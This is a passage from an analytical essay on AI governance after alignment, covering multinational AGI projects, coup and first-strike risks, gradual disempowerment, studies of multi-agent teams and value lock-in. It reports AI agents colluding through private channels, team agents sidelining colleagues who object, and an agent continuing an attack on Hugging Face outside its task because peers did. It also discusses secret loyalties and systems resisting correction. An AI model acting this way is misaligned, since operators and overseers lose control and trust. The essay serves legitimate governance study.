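This depends on progress being very fast, continuing for a long time and staying inside one project. Forethought treats all three conditions as uncertain. If rivals catch up within months, or the new technology takes years to spread through the economy, existing governments have time to respond.

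Forethought tentatively thinks the possibility makes government leadership more attractive than private leadership. A company would by default align its AGI to its chief executive or its corporate governance. Aligning it to the chief executive would probably mean autocracy. If it were aligned to corporate governance, the executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Democratic institutions have at least had practice at governing political power. The government would probably take over a successful private project anyway, and would then have to improvise in a hurry.

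The same paper contains a good reason to doubt this conclusion. It says that a private company is the type of project least likely to become a world government, because its own state has far more physical force and can step in. Nobody has that power over a state project, except foreign governments making threats. So a government project might be less dangerous if it became a world government, but also more likely to become one. Suppose a private project has a 5 per cent chance of becoming a world government, and that government would have an 80 per cent chance of being autocratic. Suppose the corresponding chances for a government project are 20 per cent and 40 per cent. The risk of world autocracy is then 4 per cent with the company and 8 per cent with the government, though different guesses could reverse the result. Forethought states that it is considering only what this scenario makes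 more desirable, not which arrangement is best overall.

Its other recommendations would reduce the danger of a state project. It recommends that several governments run the project rather than one, because the others could oppose a member that became authoritarian. It also recommends making the arrangement explicitly temporary, so that members would have to renegotiate it, and fixing each country's share of the votes, because otherwise a country could gain power by creating large numbers of digital citizens.

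More controversially, Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. It calculates that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only one more. This treats each tenfold increase as equally important, which few of the seven billion people left out would accept. A stronger, practical argument is that the United States would probably refuse to share power that widely and might build AGI alone if pressed to do so.

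### Comparing the institutional designs

No arrangement protects equally well against a rogue executive, a rogue president and a race. The last design in the table can be added to any of the others, since any kind of project could require several parties to approve changes to its model's instructions.

| Design | Who could misuse it | Who could stop them | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | The head of state or the project's leaders | Courts, legislators and staff, if they still have access; foreign governments, by making threats | Less racing at home, possibly more with foreign rivals |
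| Several competing developers | The leaders of any developer, or a government able to direct them all | Rival developers, regulators, courts and customers | Strong pressure to cut corners, which regulation and competition on safety can partly offset |
| Multinational project | Its strongest member, or enough members acting together | Other members, through votes and technical controls | Less racing among members; outsiders may still race |
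| Shared oversight of instructions | Enough approvers acting together, or anyone able to bypass them | Approvers who refuse consent, and auditors who detect a change | Little direct effect |

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the main case against a single national project. Merging the Western developers would remove the outsiders with the most expertise and the strongest motive to expose wrongdoing. The merger would also bring the project closer to the American government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The project would have no competitive reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI to protect itself with.

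A well-designed national project could reduce this problem by licensing many companies to adapt its models and compete for customers, and a law could prevent it from lobbying or investing in the media. But a competing developer sells good products because it needs the revenue, whereas a monopoly project would do so because of a policy. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring such policies once it had enormous power.

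The effect on racing is uncertain as well. A merged project would have more computing power and perhaps a bigger lead over China, which could give it time to pause. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to slow down later, even with a large lead. Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but says the question is very uncertain.

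A multinational project is meant to keep the advantages of a merger without giving one country complete control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, including the basic instructions given to the AI and the release of its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

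Under these rules nobody could outvote the United States, but it would need the support of five other founders to change the AI's basic instructions, so the other countries could together veto a change. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), meaningful foreign influence over a few decisions would provide most of the benefits of an international project and would be easier for the United States to accept.

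The plan also has to deal with an American government that stops obeying the rules after the project builds AGI. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Encrypted parts of the model weights would go to different founders, who could decrypt them only if two-thirds agreed. Forethought proposes this last measure only if it is technically feasible. That condition is important because a computer has to use the weights to run the model, so the hardware would have to prevent the people in the building from copying them. A kill switch wouldn't affect a copy that somebody had already moved elsewhere. The political check therefore depends on engineering that is unrelated to making the model obedient.

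To limit racing, members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that agreed to stop their own would receive cheap access, a share of the equity and promises to respect their sovereignty. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, to gain a lead that would later allow it to slow down. This would bring AGI sooner, which the author accepts in return for more control. The trade-off would not be worthwhile if the project gained its lead and then didn't slow down.

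Forethought tentatively considers this the best feasible option. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would be less feasible, would involve more concessions to authoritarian governments and could get stuck in the Security Council. Forethought is less sure that an international project would be better than well-regulated private companies, mainly because it would be new and bureaucratic and would still concentrate power. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* also acknowledges that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses than communications satellites did. Countries' willingness to share a satellite network is limited evidence that they would share control of a technology that might disarm them.

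Private developers could begin sharing oversight of their models' instructions without waiting for a treaty. A company could require consent from its board and an outside body before changing what its model refuses to do, and keep a record that neither could delete. This would make it harder for an executive to add a secret loyalty through official channels. Auditors could catch an executive who bypassed those channels only if they could verify whether the model in use matched the approved instructions, which current tests cannot do with certainty.

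Keeping several developers instead of merging them means that more leaders might go wrong, but each has less power. Suppose every project has a 5 per cent chance of having a leader who attempts a coup. The chance of an attempt is then 5 per cent with one project and about 23 per cent with five. If an attempt succeeds 80 per cent of the time without rivals and 10 per cent of the time against four equals, the chance of a successful coup is 4 per cent with one project and about 2.3 per cent with five. The advantage of having five projects disappears if more than about 18 per cent of attempts succeed despite the rivals. That could easily happen if one developer pulled far ahead, or if all five sold to the same government and that government attempted the coup.

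## Could a world of many aligned AI systems still go badly?

With five developers instead of one, a leader who attempts a coup has four rivals to overcome. But somebody could then use any of the five powerful systems to attack the others, and companies and governments everywhere can buy AI that does the work of their staff. Even if every system does what its operator intends, the operators may go to war, or most people may gradually lose their income and influence. The combined actions of many AI agents may also produce results that no operator wanted.

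### Would obedient AI make attack tempting?

The argument that war is likely starts with alignment in Christiano's narrow sense. Developers will probably make the first AGI follow instructions, because that seems easier than giving it good values, lets them correct its mistakes, and keeps them in charge.

The argument then assumes that the first developer won't stop others from catching up. If AI improves over years rather than days, the leader would have to use fairly conventional methods, such as sabotaging rivals' software and then watching for new projects. The people in charge might not dare to try, and an attempt might fail or start a nuclear war. If the leader doesn't stop the others, more and more people would control AI that can improve itself by doing AI research.

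Someone who controls an aligned AI could tell it to hide, build up its own factories, and strike when it was sure of winning. If the first to attack wins, waiting is dangerous for everyone, including those who would prefer peace. The argument treats this as a prisoner's dilemma with only one round, so the losers have no chance to retaliate. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although they would all do better if nobody attacked.

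The choice between striking first and waiting is a prisoner's dilemma only if a first strike is very likely to work. Say a state values victory at 100, continued peace at 80, and defeat or a failed attack at 0. If a first strike always works, attacking is worth 100, so the state should attack even if it trusts its rivals completely. If a strike works 70 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 70, and the state should wait unless it thinks a rival has more than a 12.5 per cent chance of attacking it successfully. This second case is closer to a stag hunt, in which cooperation is the best choice for anyone who expects the others to cooperate. States in a stag hunt attack because they fear being attacked, so reassurance can stop them.

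Better defence could therefore change the game. Two of the argument's premises are also hard to reconcile. If one strike can disable every rival for good, the first developer could have used it before there were many rivals. If it can't, a later attacker may fail too. A defender can reply that an early strike was possible but would have killed so many people that the leader put it off, and that weapons then became more dangerous. This reply works only if attack keeps getting easier relative to defence. That may be true in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to make and distribute vaccines. It is less clear in computer security, where an AI that finds a flaw can also help to repair it.

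Deterrence has worked so far for nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Extra holders might strengthen deterrence, because an attacker would have to expect all the others to unite against it. But deterrence works only if the victims can identify the attacker and still hit back, and every new holder is one more that could start a catastrophic war. If each holder had an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of starting one, the chance of at least one such war within 50 years would be 36 per cent with nine holders and more than 99 per cent with a hundred.

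A more hopeful reply is that every leader would have superhuman advice. If a race to attack would obviously end in disaster and a better deal was available, each leader's AI would say so. This wouldn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because a loyal adviser would correctly tell its own side to attack. But it could help a great deal in a stag hunt, where all sides want the same outcome and mainly need proof that the others won't strike. AI advisers could design inspections to supply that proof. Leaders could still ignore the advice, and an obedient AI would then carry out the attack it had advised against.

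Governance could make a bad outcome less likely by limiting how many actors have advanced AI, protecting vulnerable networks before an attack, and setting up inspections. A coalition of governments could use its AI to watch for secret projects, though this might require surveillance of almost everyone unless cryptography could protect people's privacy. It could also offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for not building their own AI, as in Forethought's plan for an international project. Even if the argument is right, a handful of governments might keep the peace for some time. But an agreement that limited AI to so few governments would bring back the danger of concentrated power.

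### Would people lose their influence without a war?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without any war, coup or disobedient AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because no country has ever managed without its people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend.

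In the scenario, AI does more and more jobs better and more cheaply than people, and firms that keep their staff lose business to competitors that automate. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI will soon have. Wages may rise at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Households have less to spend, so companies have less reason to produce for them and more reason to supply other companies' AI operations.

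AI could also make governments less responsive to their citizens. States have needed taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, which helped bring about democracy within about two generations. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing and administration would depend on its citizens even less than an oil state.

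People could face what Kulveit and colleagues call relative or absolute disempowerment. With relative disempowerment, people may live better than before but have little say in what the economy produces or what the government does. With absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI operations outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Aligned AI could give every company good advice and still bring this about. Suppose 100 companies can each save €5 million by replacing their staff with AI. Each company that does this reduces workers' spending, which lowers profits by a total of €8 million, spread equally across all 100 companies. A company that automates alone gains €4.92 million, so an honest adviser will recommend it. If all of them follow the same advice, each ends up €3 million worse off.

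*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these scenarios for combining uninterrupted progress in AI with a steady decline in human power. This is a real weak point, since mass unemployment could well interrupt that progress. Companies might lose their customers, workers might strike, and voters might elect politicians who promise to stop automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make such resistance harder but not impossible.

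The usual reply is that people would still have property, votes and their own AI advisers. Property could replace wages. For example, an economy might produce 100 a year and pay workers 60. If AI raised production to 1,000 and wages fell to zero, a 10 per cent tax on production, shared among the population, would pay out 100, more than all the lost wages. Nobody would need to be poor unless the prices of basic goods rose faster.

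People would need a claim on the proceeds of AI that the government couldn't easily cancel. The poorer half of American households own only about 1 per cent of the country's shares, so most of them would depend on a payment from the state. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Most countries also have no leading AI company to tax, so they would have to rely on foreign governments to share the proceeds.

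Votes gave Alaskans some protection. The next governor won office in 2018 after promising a full dividend, although the legislature has usually paid less. Pensioners are a more encouraging example. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote and partly because workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs workers and taxpayers. So elections can protect people who don't work, at least in countries where most others do, but nobody has tested this in a country whose government needs hardly anyone's labour.

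Aligned AI advisers would help people understand new laws, notice when a policy hurt them and organise against it. They would also help companies and ministries, which could afford far more of them. An adviser also can't give its user bargaining power. A striking nurse has influence because the hospital needs her, and if it stops needing her, good advice won't replace that influence.

Governments could write a public share of AI profits into their constitutions, or give people shares of their own instead of an allowance. Giving people shares would partly address Kulveit and colleagues' concern that state redistribution could backfire by giving the government economic power over people who have lost their own leverage over it. Countries could also reserve certain decisions in the courts, the army and the tax office for humans. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and of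 major company decisions, so that people could see the change happening. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places much of the work after deployment, when society has to manage how it uses AI and make sure that people's needs are met. Workers could win all of this more easily while they could still strike. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

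### Do aligned agents make aligned groups?

Gerrit Großmann, a computer scientist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks aligned systems could also fail through their combined effects. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) claims that alignment does not "compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems isn't necessarily aligned. Engineers would have to establish alignment again for the group, and again for the group's dealings with people and institutions. The paper also argues that nobody can define alignment precisely or guarantee it, but the claim about groups applies even if a single system meets an agreed specification.

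Public consultations are a simple example. Writing an objection takes an evening, so a planning office receives only a few hundred and can read each one. If a million residents each ask an assistant to send a well-argued objection, the office can no longer read them all, even though every assistant did what it was asked.

Stock markets have already had a failure of this kind. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. American regulators found that an investment firm's program had been selling futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago exchange gave buyers time to return. Prosecutors later charged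 a British trader whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure, but most of the programs seem to have been doing what their owners wanted.

Großmann cites four papers on groups of AI agents. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied whether agents follow a majority. They usually put 50 copies of one model in a group, gave each copy one of two opinions, and then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked which it supported. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, from immigration policy to cats and dogs. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the formula

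*P* = ½ × [1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The group's current opinion, *m*, runs from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. *β* measures how strongly the model conforms, and *h* measures its own leaning. With *β* at 2 and *h* at 0.2, for example, an agent chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6 per cent of the time when 95 per cent of the group disagrees.

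The group can stay stuck on an opinion that its members would not otherwise favour if conformity is strong enough and the leaning weak enough. This was possible for more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B and for about 30 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. On one social question, Gemma agents that started evenly split always settled on one side, but nearly always settled on the other if 45 of the 50 began there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion also moved the group, which kept its new opinion after they left. But on renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the group returned to its original view even after the researchers added 225 such agents.

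De Marzo and colleagues use "aligned" to mean only that an agent follows its model's usual leaning. The agents saw no evidence or arguments, kept no memory, and had to reply with only an opinion. Most of the models were small, with step-by-step reasoning off or minimal. The experiment shows that testing one agent can fail to reveal what a group will do. It doesn't show that the group would do anything dangerous. A real incident, the July attack on Hugging Face, is more worrying. According to METR's report, quoted by Großmann, one of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack was outside its intended task but continued because its peers were doing it.

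Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave agents more realistic work. They compared, on 12 tasks, a single Claude agent with a team of agents running the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on American enforcement cases, such as raising a bank's profits where a real lender had discriminated against borrowers. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In each project, the less ethical solution scored better on the business goal.

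Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.1 did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference on those jobs. People who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also rated the teams' work less ethical, at an average of 0.38 out of 1 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

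The teams went wrong much as human organisations do, and none of the failures required deliberate wrongdoing. Managers divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, stopped considering the ethics of the whole project. When some agents objected, their colleagues stopped emailing them. Reviewers ran the existing tests and approved work that conflicted with their own.

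A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did much better on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

On news recommendations, teams and single agents both became more cautious by the same amount with the newer model, so the gap between them stayed the same. Shen and colleagues did not find a similar overall gap for OpenAI's models. Better training of individual models can therefore close much of the gap, but not reliably. Both Claude models are well behind Anthropic's current ones.

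Agents might also form alliances within a group. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared goal in simulated hospitals, software teams and meeting schedules, then opened a private channel between two of them without suggesting that they use it against the others. With 11 of 19 models, the pair gained some advantage over the other agents compared with groups that had no private channel. That count is weak evidence by itself, because at least 11 models would show a gain about a third of the time if the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to show a gain or a loss. The channel had little effect on the whole group's performance. Großmann's summary, that private communication can reduce collective performance, fits better with the runs where the researchers told the pair to put its own interests first.

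The fourth paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), makes the broadest claim, that safety depends on how agents are connected and in what order they act rather than on the models themselves. For instance, an early judgement can spread through a group whether or not it is correct. But Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of their consulting team and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the structure but did depend strongly on the model. The order of agents may matter more when each one passes a decision to the next than when they all exchange emails, but the claim that models don't matter is too strong.

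Großmann acknowledges that the four papers use different definitions of alignment and that none establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore can't show that perfectly aligned agents would fail as a group. They do show that existing safety training sometimes fails when agents work in teams, which is the more urgent problem for anyone using such teams now. Cases like the flooded planning office, where perfectly obedient agents serve people who want different things, better support the general claim that aligned agents can fail as a group.

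Governance can address how AI systems behave as a group. Stock exchanges already stop trading automatically when prices move too fast, and regulators could require similar pauses in other markets where agents trade. A planning office could accept only one objection per resident. Developers could test whole teams of agents before release, and the law could make whoever deploys a team responsible for what it does. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the agents' private channel and checking their claims each reduced collusion significantly.

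### What if AI is a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will change society fast enough for events like these to overwhelm it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. However quickly new models appear, a hospital still has to test them, retrain staff, settle who is liable and reorganise the work. They expect much of people's future work to be supervising AI. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have the technology, partly because restrictions concentrate power.

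If they are right, gradual disempowerment becomes much less likely. Wages would fall slowly or not at all, states would still need their citizens, and voters would have time to respond. Group failures would still happen, but institutions could learn from small ones, as stock exchanges did. Großmann agrees that people and institutions shape the effects of AI, but replies that institutions also adapt to what AI makes possible, which can create new dangers. For example, a company that supervises its agents closely today may stop once its competitors do.

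Narayanan and Kapoor's view is weakest on war. Their essay leaves out military AI, and a government that fears an attack may adopt new weapons faster than a hospital adopts new software. Their argument is also more about the speed of adoption than of invention, so rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't refute it. It would be much harder to defend if large employers began running whole departments without people.

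### What alignment would change

Alignment makes some group failures less likely. An agent that wants what its operator wants has no reason to conspire against the operator or hide a fault. Better training also seems to make agents less likely to forget a project's purpose when they share the work. Alignment also reduces the risk that a military system starts a war by pursuing its own aim.

Alignment does not by itself resolve conflicts between the operators of AI systems. A country that fears its neighbour will still fear it, and residents with opposing views will still send conflicting letters to the planning office. Aligned AI may help them find a compromise if they want one. Alignment also gives governments no new reason to serve citizens whose labour they no longer need.

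Alignment could make economic displacement worse by speeding it up. An employer who can't trust an agent has to keep someone to check its work, and that person loses the job when the agent becomes reliable. Alignment could also make a first strike more tempting, as it could a coup, by making success more likely. In the earlier example, a state would do better to attack if its chance of success were above 80 per cent, even if it trusted its rivals. Defenders would have reliable AI too, so the chance of success might fall instead. But if alignment is solved quickly, employers and armies will have less reason to hold back, and governments will have less time to agree on inspections or secure people a share of the profits.

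## Can these questions wait until aligned AI can help answer them?

If alignment succeeds, AI might greatly help governments that are short of time. They could ask it to draft a treaty, predict the effects of a new tax, or simulate an election under twenty sets of rules before choosing one. People who write rules for that world now may be wasting their effort on work that AI could soon do better.

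Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that many jobs can't wait for aligned superintelligence, though some should, including much of the manual search for new drugs. It is responding to the objection that alignment is the only thing to work on now. According to that objection, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else people prepared will matter, while people can use an aligned one to solve their other problems.

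Some safety researchers already expect to hand over a great deal to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats full or nearly full deference to AI as one of the main strategies for handling AI risk. Under this strategy, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions.

A commenter on the forum post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* objects that nobody has shown superintelligence can be aligned at all. This is a fair criticism of the paper, but it applies equally to a plan to wait for a superintelligence's advice.

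### Doing what people want or doing what is right

How much can wait depends on what the AI is aligned to. A commenter on the essay *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that people use "alignment" to mean either building AI that does what people want or building a superintelligence that works out what is ethical and then behaves that way. The commenter thinks almost nobody is working on the second.

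The objection is very strong if somebody does build the ethical version. Another commenter argues that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the remaining problems by itself. It would refuse to help anyone with a coup, and it would share the proceeds of automation, if that was right, without a law requiring it to. Early work on governance would then matter only for the years before the superintelligence arrived.

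An AI that does what people want leaves far more for people to decide. The essay gives the example of factory farming, which continues even though moral philosophers almost unanimously consider it wrong. An obedient AI could explain the philosophers' arguments perfectly to a farm minister and then help the minister increase production. If several ministers wanted different things, the AI would still need a rule about whom to obey.

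There are also reasons to doubt that the ethical version will come first. Training needs a way to grade answers, and according to the essay, experts may not be able to grade philosophy at the level required. They can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether he is better than Hume. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) adds a commercial reason. Companies want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial, so they are unlikely to build one that is unsure about morality and tries to find out what is really good.

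Safety concerns support the same conclusion. Most developers would want a powerful system to be corrigible, meaning that they could correct or retrain it. A system that always did what was right might sometimes have to resist correction, and its developers could not easily tell this resistance from misalignment. People would have to decide whether to give such a system the final say, and they could hardly settle that by asking it.

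### Decisions that come before the help

A group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country. It would then control the better systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to restore the old constitution. Forethought expects this danger to arrive before the danger of AI taking over on its own, because a takeover is easier with help from powerful people. A legislature therefore can't postpone deciding who may give orders to military AI. Most rules on nanotechnology can wait because Forethought expects that technology to come late, though Forethought would like at least a few people to develop expertise now.

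People in power may also not ask for advice, or may ignore it. Researchers have spent decades finding better ways to vote than giving each person one vote for one candidate, but Forethought knows of no major institution that has made much use of their work. The main exception is instant-runoff voting, which specialists do not rate highly. Better advice from AI would not remove the main obstacle, which is that a new voting system changes who has power, and those who won under the old one have to approve it.

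Rules giving courts, legislators and opposition parties access to AI as good as the president's are hard to postpone, because a president who already had much better advice than everyone else would have to agree to give up the advantage. The rate of a tax on AI profits can wait, because legislatures revise tax rates regularly and finance ministries usually want good forecasts of revenue.

Even governments that want advice can't act on all of it quickly. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, started under interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. AI might have drafted the permanent agreements in a minute, but governments would still have had to decide whether to trust one another. Countries that want a joint AGI project or an international inspectorate should therefore start early. They can settle the permanent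 voting rules later, when they know more, as Intelsat's members did. Intelsat's interim terms also helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. Suppose China thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of getting there first and controlling everything, and an 80 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. It should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources, because the world would be so much richer that a fifth of it would satisfy most of what China wants. The United States should likewise prefer a guaranteed 80 per cent to an 80 per cent chance of everything. Once one country has won, it has no reason to offer such a deal. The two countries therefore need to agree to share before then, though each can decide later how to spend its portion. The agreement would be hard to make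 binding, because the winner would also be the country best able to break it.

### How lock-in could happen

Lock-in would make lost opportunities permanent. Rulers have often tried to lock in their values, but they died, their successors disagreed with them, and wars and inventions upset their plans. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) draws on *AGI and lock-in* by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman to explain how AI could remove these obstacles.

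Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It aligns an AGI to the constitution and gives it control of enforcement, including the robots that serve as police and soldiers. It keeps copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so no single attack can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, officials or other AIs reload the original copy to check that those systems still follow the constitution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such institutions could competently pursue a set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

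The process could begin before any of that was possible. A government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to find a way to keep it for another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government might therefore become impossible to dislodge during the first ten years, while its power still looked temporary.

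In a forum post on improving the long-term future, MacAskill estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years. He also expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover. These are his personal judgements, and the argument for lock-in is stronger on how it could happen than on how likely it is.

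Critics doubt that anything would last so long. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* argues that a power dominating Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. It also objects that MacAskill's remedy for the entrenchment of a dominant culture requires a central power strong enough to hold back change for a while. A commenter on MacAskill's post argues that settlements around different stars would be too far apart to keep a single culture. Distance might not matter if each settlement had its own copy of the enforcing AGI, but the copies would have to stay accurate without supervision.

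How long a lock-in lasts matters when comparing it with extinction, which is permanent. It matters much less when deciding whether to prepare, since an unjust government that lasted 500 years would be bad enough to justify preparing.

Space law is a nearer example. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. In its 2025 paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, Forethought expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Governments can't safely postpone deciding whether the first country to reach a resource may keep it, but they could postpone the much harder question of how to divide up other star systems if they agreed not to send probes to settle them in the meantime.

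### "Better Futures"

MacAskill's "Better Futures" series makes the broadest case for working on such questions now. It distinguishes Surviving (avoiding catastrophe) from Flourishing (how good the future is if people survive), and MacAskill compares how much the world would gain by completely solving each problem. His estimates are close to those in the top row of this table, where gains are in percentage points of the best feasible future.

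| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |

On the figures in the top row, raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival. But nobody can solve either problem completely, so this comparison is little help in deciding where to spend the next euro. If a grant could remove 1 per cent of the risk to survival, the same money spent on Flourishing would do as much good by closing about 0.03 per cent of the gap between the expected future and the best one. Although that fraction is small, nobody has a reliable way to measure such a change.

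He recommends work in six areas, which *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* summarises:

- preventing autocracy after AGI
- designing the governance of any project to build superintelligence
- agreeing rules for the use of space
- deciding what character AI should have, so that an adviser to a politician would challenge bad ideas instead of flattering
- working out what rights AI systems should have
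- building AI tools for forecasting, checking facts and negotiating

AI rights are the clearest example of a question that people don't yet know how to answer. If AI systems can suffer and have no rights, the harm could be enormous, because digital minds might eventually outnumber people many times over. But if they did outnumber people and each had a vote, they would control every election. A government that permanently granted or denied them rights would therefore be taking a large risk.

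MacAskill proposes that major new laws expire unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He also suggests that a space agreement could take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy had reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Several of his other proposals, including delaying space settlement and slowing the intelligence explosion, would also give people more time to decide. Like those who object to early work, he wants future people to make the hardest decisions with better advice, but he thinks somebody has to keep those decisions open until then.

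*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" but argues that he overestimates how well anyone can predict the effects of acting now. For example, he shows that events this century could have lasting effects, but not that anyone can tell which effects would be good. People who lived forever might entrench their prejudices, or they might learn from their mistakes and become wiser than any mortal. A space treaty signed now could be worse than one written later with help from superintelligence.

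The review also criticises the series for using a model of the future in which value can't fall below zero. People might spread wild animals that suffer to other planets, mistreat digital minds or punish wrongdoers excessively. If such futures are likely enough, giving humanity more power could do harm. MacAskill says that the risk of astronomical suffering deserves serious attention and might be the top priority, but the series concentrates on improving good futures.

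A disagreement in the comments on his list of projects is more relevant to politics. One commenter noted that the series brings longtermists some of the way back to ordinary aims such as peace, democracy and good government, which they thought was good in one sense but perhaps also suspicious. Another replied that people agree much more about what they want to avoid than about what they want to achieve, and that promoting peace or democracy won't matter if one superintelligence decides everything. The first point in that reply favours rules that stop anyone from deciding the future alone, since people with very different ideals can support those rules.

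### When is it better to act early?

Suppose a charity wants a lasting rule against permanent claims to resources in space. A campaign now would have a 10 per cent chance of success. A campaign in ten years, with good advice from AI, would have a 30 per cent chance if the question were still open.

Suppose a charity can afford only one campaign, which has a 10 per cent chance of success now, or 30 per cent if the charity waits and the question is still open. It should wait unless the chance that the question will have closed by then is more than two in three. If the chance of an intelligence explosion within ten years is one in three, and every such explosion closes the question, waiting gives a 20 per cent chance of success, twice the chance from acting now. But if a treaty conference next year has an 80 per cent chance of settling the question for good, waiting gives only 6 per cent, and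 the charity should campaign before the conference.

A charity that can afford both campaigns does better still. If there is a one-in-three chance that the question closes, running both gives the charity a 28 per cent chance of getting a rule (10 per cent now, plus 20 per cent of the remaining 90), compared with 20 per cent if it only waits.

That assumes the early rule is as good as the later one. Suppose people know less now and would write a worse rule, which nobody could then replace. The early campaign still helps if its rule would be at least a fifth as good as the later one. Below that, it does harm by blocking the better rule. The review raises this worry about space treaties, and it is a good argument for renewal clauses. If the early rule expired after ten years, the later campaign could go ahead whether or not the early one had succeeded. The clause would help less if the countries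 that benefited from a bad rule could renew it without the others' agreement.

### Would a pause be better than research?

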